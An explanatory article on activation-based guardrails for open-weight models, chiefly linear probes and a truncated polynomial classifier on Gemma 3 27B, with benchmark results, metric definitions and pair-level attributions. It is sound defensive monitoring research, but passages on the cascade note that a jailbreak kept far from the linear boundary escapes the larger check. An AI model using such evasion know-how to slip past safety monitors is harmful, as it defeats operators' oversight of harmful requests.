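# Activation-based safety guardrails for open-weight language models and what neuron-level explanations add

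## How a guardrail can read a model's internal state

An activation-based guardrail is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations to judge whether a request is harmful. Activations are the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text, many thousands for each word. The guardrail combines some of them into a single score and flags the request if the score is high enough. The model's operator can then block the request, log it or send it to a slower check.

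The more familiar tool is a guard model, a second language model that takes the text of a request or reply and labels it safe or unsafe. A guard model has to process the whole text again, whereas an activation-based guardrail uses numbers that the first model computes anyway, so it can be tiny. The simplest version for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google DeepMind, has 5,377 parameters, while guard models have billions.

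Another advantage of small classifiers like these is that the simpler ones compute their score as a sum, so one can list how much each of the model's internal units (neurons) contributed to a given verdict. It is much less clear whether a human reviewer can learn anything from such a list.

### Who can build one

Building a guardrail of this kind requires access to the model's activations. Customers who use a closed model through its developer's interface receive only text. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so outside deployers have access to the activations their own machines compute.

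Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The largest takes up 54 GB in its raw 16-bit form and 14.1 GB when compressed to 4 bits, before counting the working memory for a long conversation. The European Open Source AI Index dates the 27B model to March 2025 and lists its weights as a gated download under Google's own terms of use, with no details of the pre-training data and no training code. None of those gaps gets in the way of a guardrail, which needs only the finished parameters and a pile of labelled requests. The model's page on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the download, gives the few lines of Python that load it. (The same freedom lets anyone else run the weights with no guardrail at all.)

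In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) ran their most detailed guardrail tests on Gemma 3 27B, so its dimensions are the most relevant here, although Gemma 4 has since succeeded it. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) presents models with 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The 31B model scores 84.3 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, far above Gemma 3 27B's 42.4.

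### From a request to a vector

When someone asks the model how to open a locked car, a tokenizer first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 262,000. The model then looks up a vector of 5,376 numbers for each token. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, which passes from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to the stream.

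Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes the order of operations inside each layer, which starts with attention. Attention gives each token a weighted mix of information from itself and the tokens before it. In 52 of the layers, attention reaches back only 1,024 tokens, and in the other ten it reaches back to the start of the text.

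Then comes the feed-forward block, which handles each token on its own. It multiplies the vector by two matrices to get two lists of 21,504 numbers. It passes one list through a nonlinear function (GeLU, which pushes strongly negative inputs to nearly zero and lets large positive ones through almost unchanged), multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and maps the product back to 5,376 numbers with a third matrix. With h for a token's vector, A for attention and F for the feed-forward block, a layer does this:

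h ← h + N(A(N(h)))

h ← h + N(F(N(h)))

Each N is a normalisation, a rescaling with its own learned settings. A also uses the vectors of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary and uses those scores to pick the next token.

A guardrail reads the residual stream at a chosen layer. A request of T tokens produces T vectors there, but the classifier needs a single vector as input. Oldfield and colleagues use the mean, z = (h₁ + … + h_T)/T, at layer 32 or layer 40. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) uses only the last token's vector, which its guardrail takes from the final layer, just before the model produces the first token of its reply.

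Averaging the token vectors and using only the last one both lose information. In a mean over a 2,000-token document, a dangerous sentence of 20 tokens directly contributes one per cent of the total, though attention will have spread some trace of it to the tokens that follow. The last token's vector can draw on everything before it, but it also has to carry the information used to predict the next word. Choosing the layer takes trial and error, and Oldfield and colleagues concede that every activation monitor needs some search for a good one.

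### Two things called a neuron

Oldfield and colleagues use "neuron 4830" to mean one entry of z, the (averaged) residual-stream vector of 5,376 numbers. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) also uses "neuron" this way. It lists 3,584 neurons per layer for Gemma 2 9B, which is the width of that model's residual stream. "Residual coordinate" is a less ambiguous name for such an entry.

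Other researchers use "neuron" only for the hidden units of the feed-forward block, of which there are 21,504 in each layer. These are called MLP neurons, after "multilayer perceptron", the older name for this kind of block. The configuration file that a user posted on the model's Hugging Face page lists the same width, which is four times that of the residual stream. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so it has 1,333,248 MLP neurons in total.

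Confusing MLP neurons with residual coordinates matters once someone offers neurons as an explanation. An MLP neuron computes one number from the incoming vector, using a nonlinearity, and adds a fixed direction to the residual stream in proportion to that number. In Gemma 3, the normalisation after the block changes the length of what the neuron adds, depending on the rest of the block's output, but not its direction. A residual coordinate has no such specific function. Its value after forty layers is the original embedding entry plus eighty additions, two from each layer. Later layers, like a probe, take weighted sums over all the coordinates, so a concept can lie along any direction and has no particular reason to align with a single coordinate.

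*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* argues more generally that we should not expect a transformer's intermediate activations to be naturally interpretable, because training never pushes them towards natural language. This argument seems to apply equally to MLP neurons, although individual neurons could still turn out to be readable.

### The linear probe

The simplest guardrail is a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations:

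s = w₀ + w·z = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₃₇₆z₅₃₇₆

The builder fits the weights to labelled requests by logistic regression and leaves the language model unchanged. The raw score s is the logit. A sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), converts it to a probability, and the guardrail flags the request if p exceeds a threshold. Oldfield and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 throughout, which is equivalent to flagging requests with s above zero.

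A toy model with three residual coordinates is enough to see it work. Let a request have two tokens, with vectors (3, −2, 0.5) and (1, 0, 0.5), so that the mean is z = (2, −1, 0.5). Let the trained weights be w = (0.8, 0.3, −1.2) and w₀ = −0.4. Then

s = −0.4 + (0.8 × 2) + (0.3 × −1) + (−1.2 × 0.5) = −0.4 + 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.3

and p is about 0.57, so the guardrail flags the request. Each product is exactly what its coordinate added to the logit, and here the first coordinate outweighs everything else. Now give the same weights the last token's vector in place of the mean. The score becomes −0.4 + 0.8 + 0 − 0.6 = −0.2, p falls to 0.45, and the request goes through. In practice a builder would train separate weights for each way of pooling the tokens, but the example shows how much can hang on the choice.

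Polynomial probes add products of coordinates to this sum. Before reaching for them it makes sense to ask how far the plain sum goes.

### Does a flat cut separate harmful from harmless?

A linear probe divides a 5,376-dimensional space with a flat boundary. It works only if most harmful requests fall on one side and most harmless ones on the other.

Saglam and colleagues looked for such boundaries in 11 open models using a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the flat boundary with the widest margin between two groups. They began with abstracts from six scientific fields. In the later layers, most pairs of fields were perfectly separable. Most stayed highly separable even when the researchers masked half or more of the field-specific keywords, so hidden states evidently hold more than a list of the words in the text. But computer science and electrical engineering, which share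 a lot of vocabulary, stopped being separable when 10 per cent of the keywords were masked.

The safety test used WildJailbreak, a dataset that labels each prompt as harmful or benign in intent and as direct or adversarial in wording. An adversarial prompt wraps the request in a story or some other trick. In the final layer of the tested chat models, direct harmful and direct benign prompts formed well-separated clusters, and both were separate from the adversarial prompts. But harmful adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, overlapped with benign adversarial ones, so the separation was weakest where an operator would most want a guardrail.

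This evidence has some weight, but the safety finding depends on the WildJailbreak dataset alone, as Saglam and colleagues acknowledge. They ran the keyword-masking test only on the scientific abstracts, so it is unclear how much the safety finding reflects vocabulary. The guardrail they later built is a six-layer neural network with 13.9 million parameters, so its success does not show that a linear boundary would have been enough.

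With too few training requests, a probe can separate them perfectly even if their labels are random. In d dimensions, a flat cut can separate any d + 1 points in general position, whatever their labels. For Gemma 3 27B, that is 5,377 requests. Saglam and colleagues dropped two scientific fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts for this reason. Training on far more requests than there are dimensions, and scoring the probe on requests left out of training, avoids the problem.

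### Counting hits and false alarms

Scoring needs a few definitions. Say a guardrail processes 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful (the counts are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the guardrail flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, 80 of 170, or 47 per cent. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that the guardrail flags, 90 of 900, or 10 per cent. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which comes to 59 per cent here. Accuracy is 89 per cent, slightly below the 90 per cent that a guardrail would score if it never flagged anything.

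Guardrail papers tend to lead with F1, but F1 depends on how common harmful requests are in the test set, because precision does. Recall and the false alarm rate do not change with the proportion of harmful requests.

A real case gives results much like those in the table. Oldfield and colleagues took a linear probe from layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B and ran it on ToxicChat, a set of 5,083 user prompts, about 7 per cent of them labelled toxic. Recall was 78.7 per cent and the false alarm rate was 12.5 per cent, but precision was only 32.8 per cent, so about two flags in three were wrong. F1 was 46.3. The researchers attributed the low precision mainly to a difference in labelling rules. For example, ToxicChat labels "Show me some bikini wallpapers" harmless, but their more complex probes flagged it. Labelling surely explains part of the low precision, but the rarity of toxic prompts also accounts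 for much of it. At the same recall and false alarm rate, a test set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless prompts would have given a precision of 86 per cent. Harmful requests are likely to be even rarer in ordinary traffic than in ToxicChat.

### WildGuardMix and the guard models

The probe in that test was trained on WildGuardMix, a dataset by Han and colleagues (2024) with about 86,800 training items and 1,700 test items, each labeled harmful or harmless. Many of the prompts are adversarial, which makes it a hard benchmark. The dataset is also big enough to avoid the coin-toss problem. After Oldfield and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training items for validation, about 69,000 remained, roughly thirteen times the number of coordinates in Gemma 3 27B's activation vector.

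The linear probe at layer 32 reached an F1 of 97.8 on the validation items and 88.0 on the test set. For the other three models, test F1 ranged from 83.2 (Llama 3.2 3B) to 86.7 (gpt-oss-20b). This is better evidence for linear separability than clusters in a single dataset, since the probe is linear and the requests are new to it. The separation is only rough, though. If precision and recall were both 88 per cent, about one harmful request in eight would get through. The validation items come from the same pool as the training items, while the test items presumably differ from them. Live traffic will differ more, so the ten-point drop from validation to test suggests that performance could fall further in use.

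Guard models are the natural yardstick for these scores. Llama Guard 3 is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that its developers fine-tuned to classify content. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and names the category of violation. ShieldGemma is Google's equivalent, built on Gemma. On the WildGuardMix test set Oldfield and colleagues measured the following, with the linear probe this time at layer 40:

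| Classifier | Parameters | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on Gemma 3 27B | 5,377 | 86.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8.0 billion | 76.9 |
| ShieldGemma 2B (best threshold) | 2.6 billion | 69.9 |

The result is striking, but the comparison favors the probe. The probe was trained on WildGuardMix and so learned that dataset's definition of harm, while the guard models used their own. The test also used a smaller ShieldGemma than the 9B and 27B versions listed on Keras' *GemmaBackbone model* page. The probe has only 5,377 weights, but it needs activations from a model with 27 billion parameters. The compute comparison is still fair for a deployer who is already running Gemma 3 27B.

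A probe is less portable than a guard model. It works only with one layer of one model, so a deployer who moves from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 has to collect new activations and retrain the probe. A guard model works on text and can be used with any language model, open or closed.

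## A polynomial guardrail for Gemma 3 27B

A linear probe gives each coordinate one fixed weight, so a given value of z₁ contributes the same amount to the score whatever the value of z₂. This means it can't separate some patterns. Suppose there are only two coordinates, and requests at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are harmful while requests at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are harmless. The linear scores of the two harmful requests add up to 2w₀ because the weights cancel, and so do the scores of the two harmless requests. No choice of weights can therefore make both harmful scores positive and both harmless scores negative. The product z₁z₂ does separate them, since it is +1 for both harmful requests and −1 for both harmless ones.

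Oldfield and colleagues released a classifier built from such products, the truncated polynomial classifier (TPC), in September 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It starts with the linear probe and adds a term for pairs of coordinates, then one for triples, and so on up to groups of five. It is called "truncated" because an operator can stop the calculation after any term and still have a working classifier.

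One motivation is growing evidence that some features inside language models do not lie along a single direction, which is all a linear probe can detect. The other is saving compute. Most requests are harmless, and many are easy to recognise, so Oldfield and colleagues argue that a monitor should use little compute on those and more on the ambiguous ones.

### Products of activations

With terms up to triples, the score is

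s = w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼₖzᵢzⱼzₖ

where the sums run over all coordinates, all pairs and all triples. The first two pieces are the linear probe. Each pair has its own weight wᵢⱼ, which is positive if a large product is evidence of a harmful request and negative if it is evidence of a harmless one.

The polynomial has too many weights. Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 residual coordinates, so the table of pair weights has 5,376², or 28.9 million, entries. The table for triples has 155 billion, nearly six times the number of parameters in Gemma, and the table for groups of five has about 4.5 × 10¹⁸. Many entries are duplicates, since z₁z₂z₃ and z₃z₁z₂ are the same product and every triple of different coordinates has six orderings. But removing them would still leave about 26 billion weights for triples, with only about 69,000 training requests to fit them on.

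Oldfield and colleagues get around this by building all the products of a given degree from a few learned directions. Let u be a vector with 5,376 entries. Squaring its dot product with the activations gives

(z·u)² = Σ uᵢuⱼzᵢzⱼ

which contains every pair of coordinates, each with the weight uᵢuⱼ. One vector therefore fills the whole table of 28.9 million pair weights. A table made from a single vector is very restricted, so the classifier adds up 64 of them, each multiplied by a learned coefficient λ. The term of degree k is

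λ₁(z·u₁)ᵏ + λ₂(z·u₂)ᵏ + … + λ₆₄(z·u₆₄)ᵏ

Each degree from 2 to 5 has its own 64 vectors and 64 coefficients. This form is called a symmetric CP decomposition of rank 64. It is symmetric because every ordering of the same coordinates gets the same weight.

The three-coordinate example from the previous section shows the effect. There the mean activation was z = (2, −1, 0.5) and the linear logit was 0.3. Add one quadratic direction, u = (0.5, −1, 0), with λ = 0.2. Then z·u = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, its square is 4, and the new term contributes 0.8. The logit rises to 1.1 and the probability from 0.57 to 0.75. Expanding the square gives

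0.25z₁² − z₁z₂ + z₂² = 1 + 2 + 1

so half of the 0.8 comes from the pair z₁ and z₂, and the other half from coordinates multiplied by themselves. An even power also discards the sign of the dot product: a request with z·u = −2 would get the same 0.8. Odd powers keep the sign.

The parameters are easy to count. The linear probe has 5,377. Each higher degree has 64 × 5,376 = 344,064 vector entries and 64 coefficients, which makes 344,128. The total is

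5,377 + 4 × (64 × 5,376 + 64) = 1,381,889

and this matches the figure that Oldfield and colleagues report. Each higher degree is exactly 64 times the size of the linear probe, and the full polynomial is 257 times its size.

This compression means the pair weights are no longer independent. Gemma's 14.4 million pairs of distinct coordinates share 344,128 parameters, so training cannot adjust the weight of one pair without changing thousands of others. Anyone with the trained parameters can still calculate the exact weight of any pair, and so split the guardrail's output into contributions from pairs of neurons.

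Oldfield and colleagues found similar scores at ranks 32, 64, 128 and 256, so the choice of 64 matters little. At rank 1 the polynomial often failed to improve reliably on the linear probe, and they recommend a rank of at least about 32. They also trained versions without the symmetry, in which every factor of a product has its own vector. By their formula, this takes about 4.8 million parameters for Gemma, three and a half times as many as the symmetric version, and it brought no clear benefit. Extending the polynomial to degree 10 also brought little improvement, as the scores levelled off.

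### Training one degree at a time

The usual way to train a polynomial is to adjust all its weights together so that the full sum classifies well. This doesn't ensure that the first two or three terms classify well by themselves, so stopping early could give poor results.

Oldfield and colleagues train the terms in order instead. They rescale the coordinates, fit the linear probe by logistic regression, and freeze it. Then they add the quadratic term and adjust only its vectors and coefficients, so as to minimise the cross-entropy loss

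L = −average of [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and p is the probability given by the linear and quadratic terms together. After 50 passes through the training data, they freeze the quadratic term too and train the cubic one, and so on up to degree 5. A developer can add higher degrees later without changing how the lower-degree versions perform.

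This makes each term a correction to the ones before it. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit is p − y. If the frozen linear probe already gives a harmful request a probability of 0.98, the slope is −0.02 and the request has almost no influence on the quadratic term. If the linear probe gives it 0.2, the slope is −0.8, forty times as steep. The higher terms learn mostly from the linear probe's mistakes and near misses. WildGuardMix may contain few of these, because the linear probe on Gemma reaches an F1 of almost 98 on held-out items from the training pool.

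Oldfield and colleagues found that all five lengths worked well when they trained the polynomial in stages, whereas shortened versions of a polynomial trained all at once did not perform reliably. Results were similar for all four models they tested. Freezing the early weights presumably makes the full-length polynomial perform somewhat worse, because those weights cannot adjust to the later ones.

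### Stopping early

An operator can use the finished polynomial in two ways. The first is to fix one degree for all requests, which Oldfield and colleagues describe as a safety dial that gives a stronger guardrail in exchange for more computation. But they concede that the scores of both TPCs and neural-network probes often fail to rise with each added term, so an operator would have to use validation data to find the best setting.

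The other way is a cascade, in which the degree depends on the request. After adding each term, the guardrail converts the running logit into a probability. It stops if the probability is at most τ or at least 1 − τ, where the operator chooses τ between 0 and 0.5. Otherwise it adds the next term.

Suppose τ is 0.1, so the guardrail stops once the probability that a request is harmful is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. A request with a linear logit of −4 has a probability of 0.02, so the guardrail classifies it as harmless after the linear term. A request with a linear logit of 0.5 has a probability of 0.62, so the guardrail adds the quadratic term. If that term is +1.8, the logit rises to 2.3 and the probability to 0.909, and the guardrail flags the request and stops. It has then used 349,505 parameters, about a quarter of the total. If a request's probability stays between 0.1 and 0.9, the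 guardrail goes through all five degrees and flags the request if the final probability is above 0.5.

Setting τ to 0.5 reduces the cascade to a linear probe, while setting it to 0 sends every request through the full polynomial. On Gemma 3 27B at layer 40, Oldfield and colleagues found that medium to high values of τ often matched the full polynomial's F1 with "only slightly more net parameters than the linear probe". The increase is slight relative to the full polynomial's size. But the quadratic term has 64 times as many parameters as the linear probe, so sending just one request in 64 to it doubles the average number of parameters used per request.

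The reduction in computation from early stopping hardly matters to anyone who already runs Gemma 3 27B. The full polynomial takes about 1.4 million multiplications per request, since it works on a single averaged vector, while Gemma takes roughly 27 billion per token. On a 100-token request, the full polynomial adds about one part in two million to Gemma's computation. Early stopping would matter more to an operator who runs many such classifiers at once or scores every token separately. In speed tests, early-exit neural networks of the same size had lower latency on very small batches of requests, but the difference disappeared on larger ones.

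The cascade also relies on the linear probe making most of its errors when its probability is close to 0.5. In *D²-Monitor*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found support for this in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing it token by token. F1 was 10 to 14 points lower for requests whose activations lay close to a linear probe's boundary at one or more steps than for requests whose activations never did. Three of the researchers, including Oldfield, had also worked on the TPC.

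Their cascade used this count to decide which requests to send to a larger probe. On WildGuardMix, between 64 and 88 per cent of the requests it sent were adversarial, compared with 47 per cent of the whole dataset. But Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker who can keep a request away from the boundary will only face the small probe. The TPC cascade has the same weakness. If a jailbreak gets a linear probability of 0.05, the guardrail with τ = 0.1 lets it through, even if the quadratic term would have caught it.

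### Results on WildGuardMix

For the main comparison, Oldfield and colleagues trained probes on four models at two layers each, using five random seeds. They picked the layer with the best validation score and reported the average F1 on the test set. They compared the TPC with three non-linear alternatives. The bilinear probe uses only pairwise products and has about a quarter of the TPC's parameters. The MLP probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer, and the early-exit MLP is a deeper network that can stop after any layer. Both MLPs have about as many parameters as the TPC.

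| Test F1 | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| Bilinear probe | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 |
| MLP probe | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| Early-exit MLP | 88.39 | 85.24 | 87.31 | 83.84 |
| TPC, degree 5 | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |

The TPC beats both neural networks on all four models, so builders lose no accuracy on this test by choosing a classifier whose terms they can inspect. It beats the linear probe by only 0.8 points on Gemma, 1.4 on gpt-oss, 1.2 on Llama and a negligible 0.04 on Qwen3. The bilinear probe does better than the TPC on Llama. On Gemma it is only 0.07 points behind, so there is little sign that triples and larger groups add anything there beyond pairs.

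Differences of this size are hard to tell from noise. The test set has about 1,700 items, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 points for an accuracy near 90 per cent. Averaging over five seeds does not reduce this error, because all five runs use the same test items. Comparisons between probes are somewhat more precise than this, because the probes are tested on the same requests and tend to fail on the same hard ones. The TPC also beats the linear probe in all four comparisons, so a small real gain seems likely on most of these models, though its size is uncertain.

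On Gemma, the TPC scores 98.34 on the validation items and does not close the linear probe's ten-point gap between validation and test. On Qwen3, it improves validation F1 over the linear probe by 1.9 points, from 95.77 to 97.62, but almost none of that gain carries over to the test. The extra terms seem to have fit something specific to the training pool, at least on Qwen3. On gpt-oss, the gain is larger on the test than on validation.

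The choice of layer matters about as much as the polynomial. At layer 40 of Gemma, the linear probe scores 86.86 and the TPC 88.50, a gain of 1.6 points. Moving the linear probe to layer 32 raises its score by 1.2 points and adds no parameters. The effect of layer choice is clearer on Llama 3.2 3B, where the TPC gains 1.2 points over the linear probe at layer 16, one of the two layers in the main comparison. Oldfield and colleagues later tried six layers and found the best validation scores for both probes at layer 12. There the linear probe scores 84.62 on the test set and the TPC 84.78, so most of the TPC's advantage disappears. In a similar search on the larger Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12 is again the best for both probes, and the TPC leads by 0.4 points on the test set.

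The strongest evidence for the higher degrees comes from particular categories of harm. Using Gemma at layer 40, Oldfield and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 10 per cent over linear probes and up to 6 per cent over neural networks in some categories. The gains of almost 10 points were in requests for individuals' private information and requests involving social stereotypes and discrimination. An operator worried about privacy might care more about this than about the average. The categories are small, though, because they divide the same 1,700 test items. In a category of 80 items, ten points would be eight requests. Choosing the largest gap among many categories also tends to exaggerate it, so the finding needs testing on a larger set of privacy requests before anyone relies on it.

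### Are guard models really worse?

The linear probe beat Llama Guard 3 8B (76.85) and ShieldGemma 2B (69.90), and the TPC beat them by more, scoring 88.50 at layer 40. Oldfield and colleagues also prompted three general-purpose models with a written safety policy and asked them to label the requests. GPT-4o-mini scored 86.63, Claude 3 Haiku 83.24 and o3-mini 82.03. The researchers did not train these models or the guard models on WildGuardMix, and they say they did not optimise the prompt much. GPT-4o-mini still came within 0.3 points of the linear probe, and all three general-purpose models are now several generations old.

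Liu and colleagues tested a guard model more fairly by fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 1B, which has an eighth of the parameters of the 8B version, on WildGuardMix itself. It reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless requests) of 89.9 on the test set, slightly above the 89.5 of their best probe cascade. The TPC's 88.50 is not macro-F1, so the scores are not directly comparable. Even so, most of the twelve-point gap between the TPC and Llama Guard 3 8B probably reflects differences in training data and labelling rules.

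A probe that roughly matches a fine-tuned guard model is still a good result, given how much less compute it needs. But the same guard model did better than the cascades when Liu and colleagues tested it on datasets it had not seen. It scored 80.4 on ToxicChat, where their cascades scored between 71.6 and 75.3. On OpenAI-Moderation, a set of 1,680 texts labelled for categories such as hate and violence, it scored 74.5 and the cascades scored between 66.8 and 70.5. All the probes they tried lost a lot of accuracy on unfamiliar data, and they regard this as an open problem for the whole approach. Reading the text with a separate model appears to generalise better, but it takes much more compute per request.

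### Beyond the training dataset

The linear probe's ToxicChat test was part of a larger comparison. Oldfield and colleagues took several probes trained on WildGuardMix, all at layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B, and tested them on other datasets.

| Test set | Probe | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Linear | 32.8 | 78.7 | 12.5 | 46.3 |
| | Early-exit MLP | 39.0 | 82.8 | 10.1 | 53.0 |
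| | TPC | 44.4 | 82.2 | 8.0 | 57.7 |
| OpenAI-Moderation | Linear | 54.1 | 85.4 | 32.6 | 66.3 |
| | Early-exit MLP | 54.0 | 89.7 | 34.5 | 67.4 |
| | TPC | 56.0 | 90.0 | 32.0 | 69.0 |

The ToxicChat result is the strongest evidence for the TPC. Of roughly 4,700 harmless prompts, the linear probe wrongly flags about 590 and the TPC about 380. The TPC also catches slightly more of the toxic prompts. Raising the linear probe's threshold could not achieve both, since it would reduce recall along with false alarms. The TPC did not behave erratically on these datasets, which is a little surprising because a polynomial could be expected to do so on new data. If an unfamiliar request doubles z·u, the fifth-degree term for that direction becomes 32 times as large.

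This result comes from one layer of one model, and other non-linear probes have a mixed record on the same transfer from WildGuardMix to ToxicChat. Liu and colleagues found that replacing a linear probe with an MLP raised macro-F1 from 67.8 to 71.1 on the diffusion model LLaDA-8B-Instruct, but lowered it from 66.5 to 65.4 on the base version.

On HarmBench, a collection of plainly harmful requests, the linear probe caught 198 of 200 and the TPC caught all 200. The test includes no harmless requests, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

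Even the TPC, with 44.4 per cent precision on ToxicChat, is wrong in more than half of its flags by that dataset's labels. Oldfield and colleagues list examples that both the TPC and the early-exit MLP flagged, and these suggest that differing labels explain only some of the flags. One is a request to see what other users have typed, which seems sensible to flag. Others look more like ordinary mistakes, such as flagging a request for a love story in which the girl dies, or one for a funny, foul-mouthed paragraph on why nobody should drink before skydiving. Few operators would want to block either of these requests, though Oldfield and colleagues call the flags reasonable.

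*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) suggests that such errors are common. On an independent set of prompts, its linear probes flagged between 29 and 42 per cent of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. The paper also reports that a threshold chosen on one dataset does not carry over to another, and recommends that anyone who deploys a probe reset the threshold and measure false alarms on their own traffic. This advice presumably applies to both the stopping rule and the verdict of a TPC cascade, since both depend on the same probabilities. Oldfield and colleagues found those probabilities reasonably well calibrated, but they could be less so on a dataset with different content or labels.

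Oldfield and colleagues also trained all the probes on a different dataset, BeaverTails, where the TPC improves on the linear probe by 0.8 points on Gemma and 2.8 on Qwen3. Qwen3's activations evidently contain something that a linear probe misses, though the TPC did not benefit from it on WildGuardMix. The early-exit MLP is slightly ahead of the TPC on three of the four models. Every non-linear probe on every model scores between 82.8 and 83.2, and *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports a similar 82.7 for a six-layer network on Llama 3.1 8B with 12.6 million parameters, nine times as many as the TPC. The labels probably limit the scores, because BeaverTails labels pairs of questions and answers, which makes the labels only a rough guide to whether the question alone is harmful.

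### Later tests and Gemma 4

No independent replication of the TPC seems to have appeared, on Gemma 4 or any other model. Liu and colleagues cite it but don't include it among the eight methods they compare with their own. Their results agree with the general pattern. On WildGuardMix, replacing a linear probe with an MLP raised macro-F1 by 0.2 to 1.8 points across four diffusion models, when both probes used activations averaged over all steps. When the probes were trained and tested on ToxicChat, the gain was 3 to 12 points. The benefit of a non-linear probe evidently depends heavily on the dataset, and it may be small on WildGuardMix.

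David and Fomin (2026) provide the nearest evidence for Gemma 4 in *Prompted to Discriminate*. They tested linear probes and several more elaborate designs, but no polynomial, on Gemma 4 12B and two other open-weight models. They used 13 datasets of jailbreaks, injected instructions and ordinary chat, and scored each dataset with a probe trained only on the others. This is a much harder test than using a held-out portion of WildGuardMix. It is also more realistic, because attacks on a deployed system will often be of a kind missing from the builder's training data.

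David and Fomin changed the activations given to the classifier without changing the classifier itself. They added a short instruction after the user's message that asked the model to classify the input, took the activations at the end of that instruction, and then removed it so that the model's reply stayed the same. On Gemma 4 12B, this raised the linear probe's AUC by 3.2 points on average. (AUC is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one.) The instruction's wording made little difference, since asking for a label of "A" or "B", with no mention of harm, still raised AUC by 2.7 points. For probes that average over token positions, as the TPC does, the gain was about 2 points.

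AUC and F1 are different measures, so these gains can't be compared directly with the TPC's. They suggest that a builder with a weak probe should examine the activations it uses before adding higher powers of them. Without the added instruction, a probe trained on some sources of malicious prompts reached an AUC of only 0.74 on a source it had not seen. With the instruction, the AUC was 0.93. The direction that separated malicious from harmless prompts had differed between sources, and the instruction aligned these directions. A polynomial could use the same activations, but nobody appears to have tried this.

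A new model may not always need a new probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that, in four model families, linear probes trained on a base model kept a similar AUC on a chat model and a reasoning model derived from it, even though the direction for harmful requests had turned by up to 35 degrees. The result applies to models that share a common ancestor. It does not cover a move from Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, because models of different sizes cannot be fine-tuned copies of one another.

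Oldfield and colleagues suggest a different next step, multiplying quantities that are more meaningful than raw activations. Their main candidate is the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) does something close to this for Gemma 2 9B. It sets each feature to 1 if it is active and 0 if it is not, then combines a few of them with logical operations. The resulting rules are small polynomials. For features a and b, "a and b" is the product ab, and "exactly one of a and b" is a + b − 2ab.

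Across 24 classification tasks, rules with an average of 3.8 features reached a mean accuracy of 80.5 per cent, compared with 81.7 per cent for probes that use all of the roughly 16,000 features at one layer. The rules had an advantage because they could draw on every layer and token. When Spanioli and David restricted them to the last token at layer 20, which the probes also used, rules of up to five operations scored 7.6 percentage points lower than the probes.

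## Tracing one Gemma 3 verdict to pairs of neurons

A polynomial guardrail and a small neural network score within a point of each other on WildGuardMix, so accuracy alone is little reason to prefer the polynomial. Oldfield and colleagues also recommend the TPC because its score divides exactly into contributions from pairs of neurons, which they demonstrate on one request to Gemma 3 27B. They use "neuron" to mean a residual coordinate.

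### From single neurons to pairs

A linear probe's logit is already the sum of a constant and one contribution per neuron, wᵢzᵢ (1.6, −0.3 and −0.6 in the earlier three-coordinate example). Researchers call this breakdown an attribution.

In the TPC's quadratic term, each of the 64 squares contains the product of two different coordinates i and j twice, once in each order. With uᵢᵣ for entry i of direction r, adding up the 64 directions gives the pair's whole contribution:

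cᵢⱼ = 2 (Σᵣ λᵣuᵢᵣuⱼᵣ) zᵢzⱼ

Training fixes everything inside the brackets, and only zᵢzⱼ changes between requests. A coordinate's product with itself appears once, so its contribution has no factor of 2.

In the three-coordinate example, with u = (0.5, −1, 0), λ = 0.2 and z = (2, −1, 0.5), the formula gives 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 × (−1) × 2 × (−1) = 0.4 for the first two coordinates as a pair. The squared terms for these coordinates add 0.2 each, which accounts for the rest of the quadratic term.

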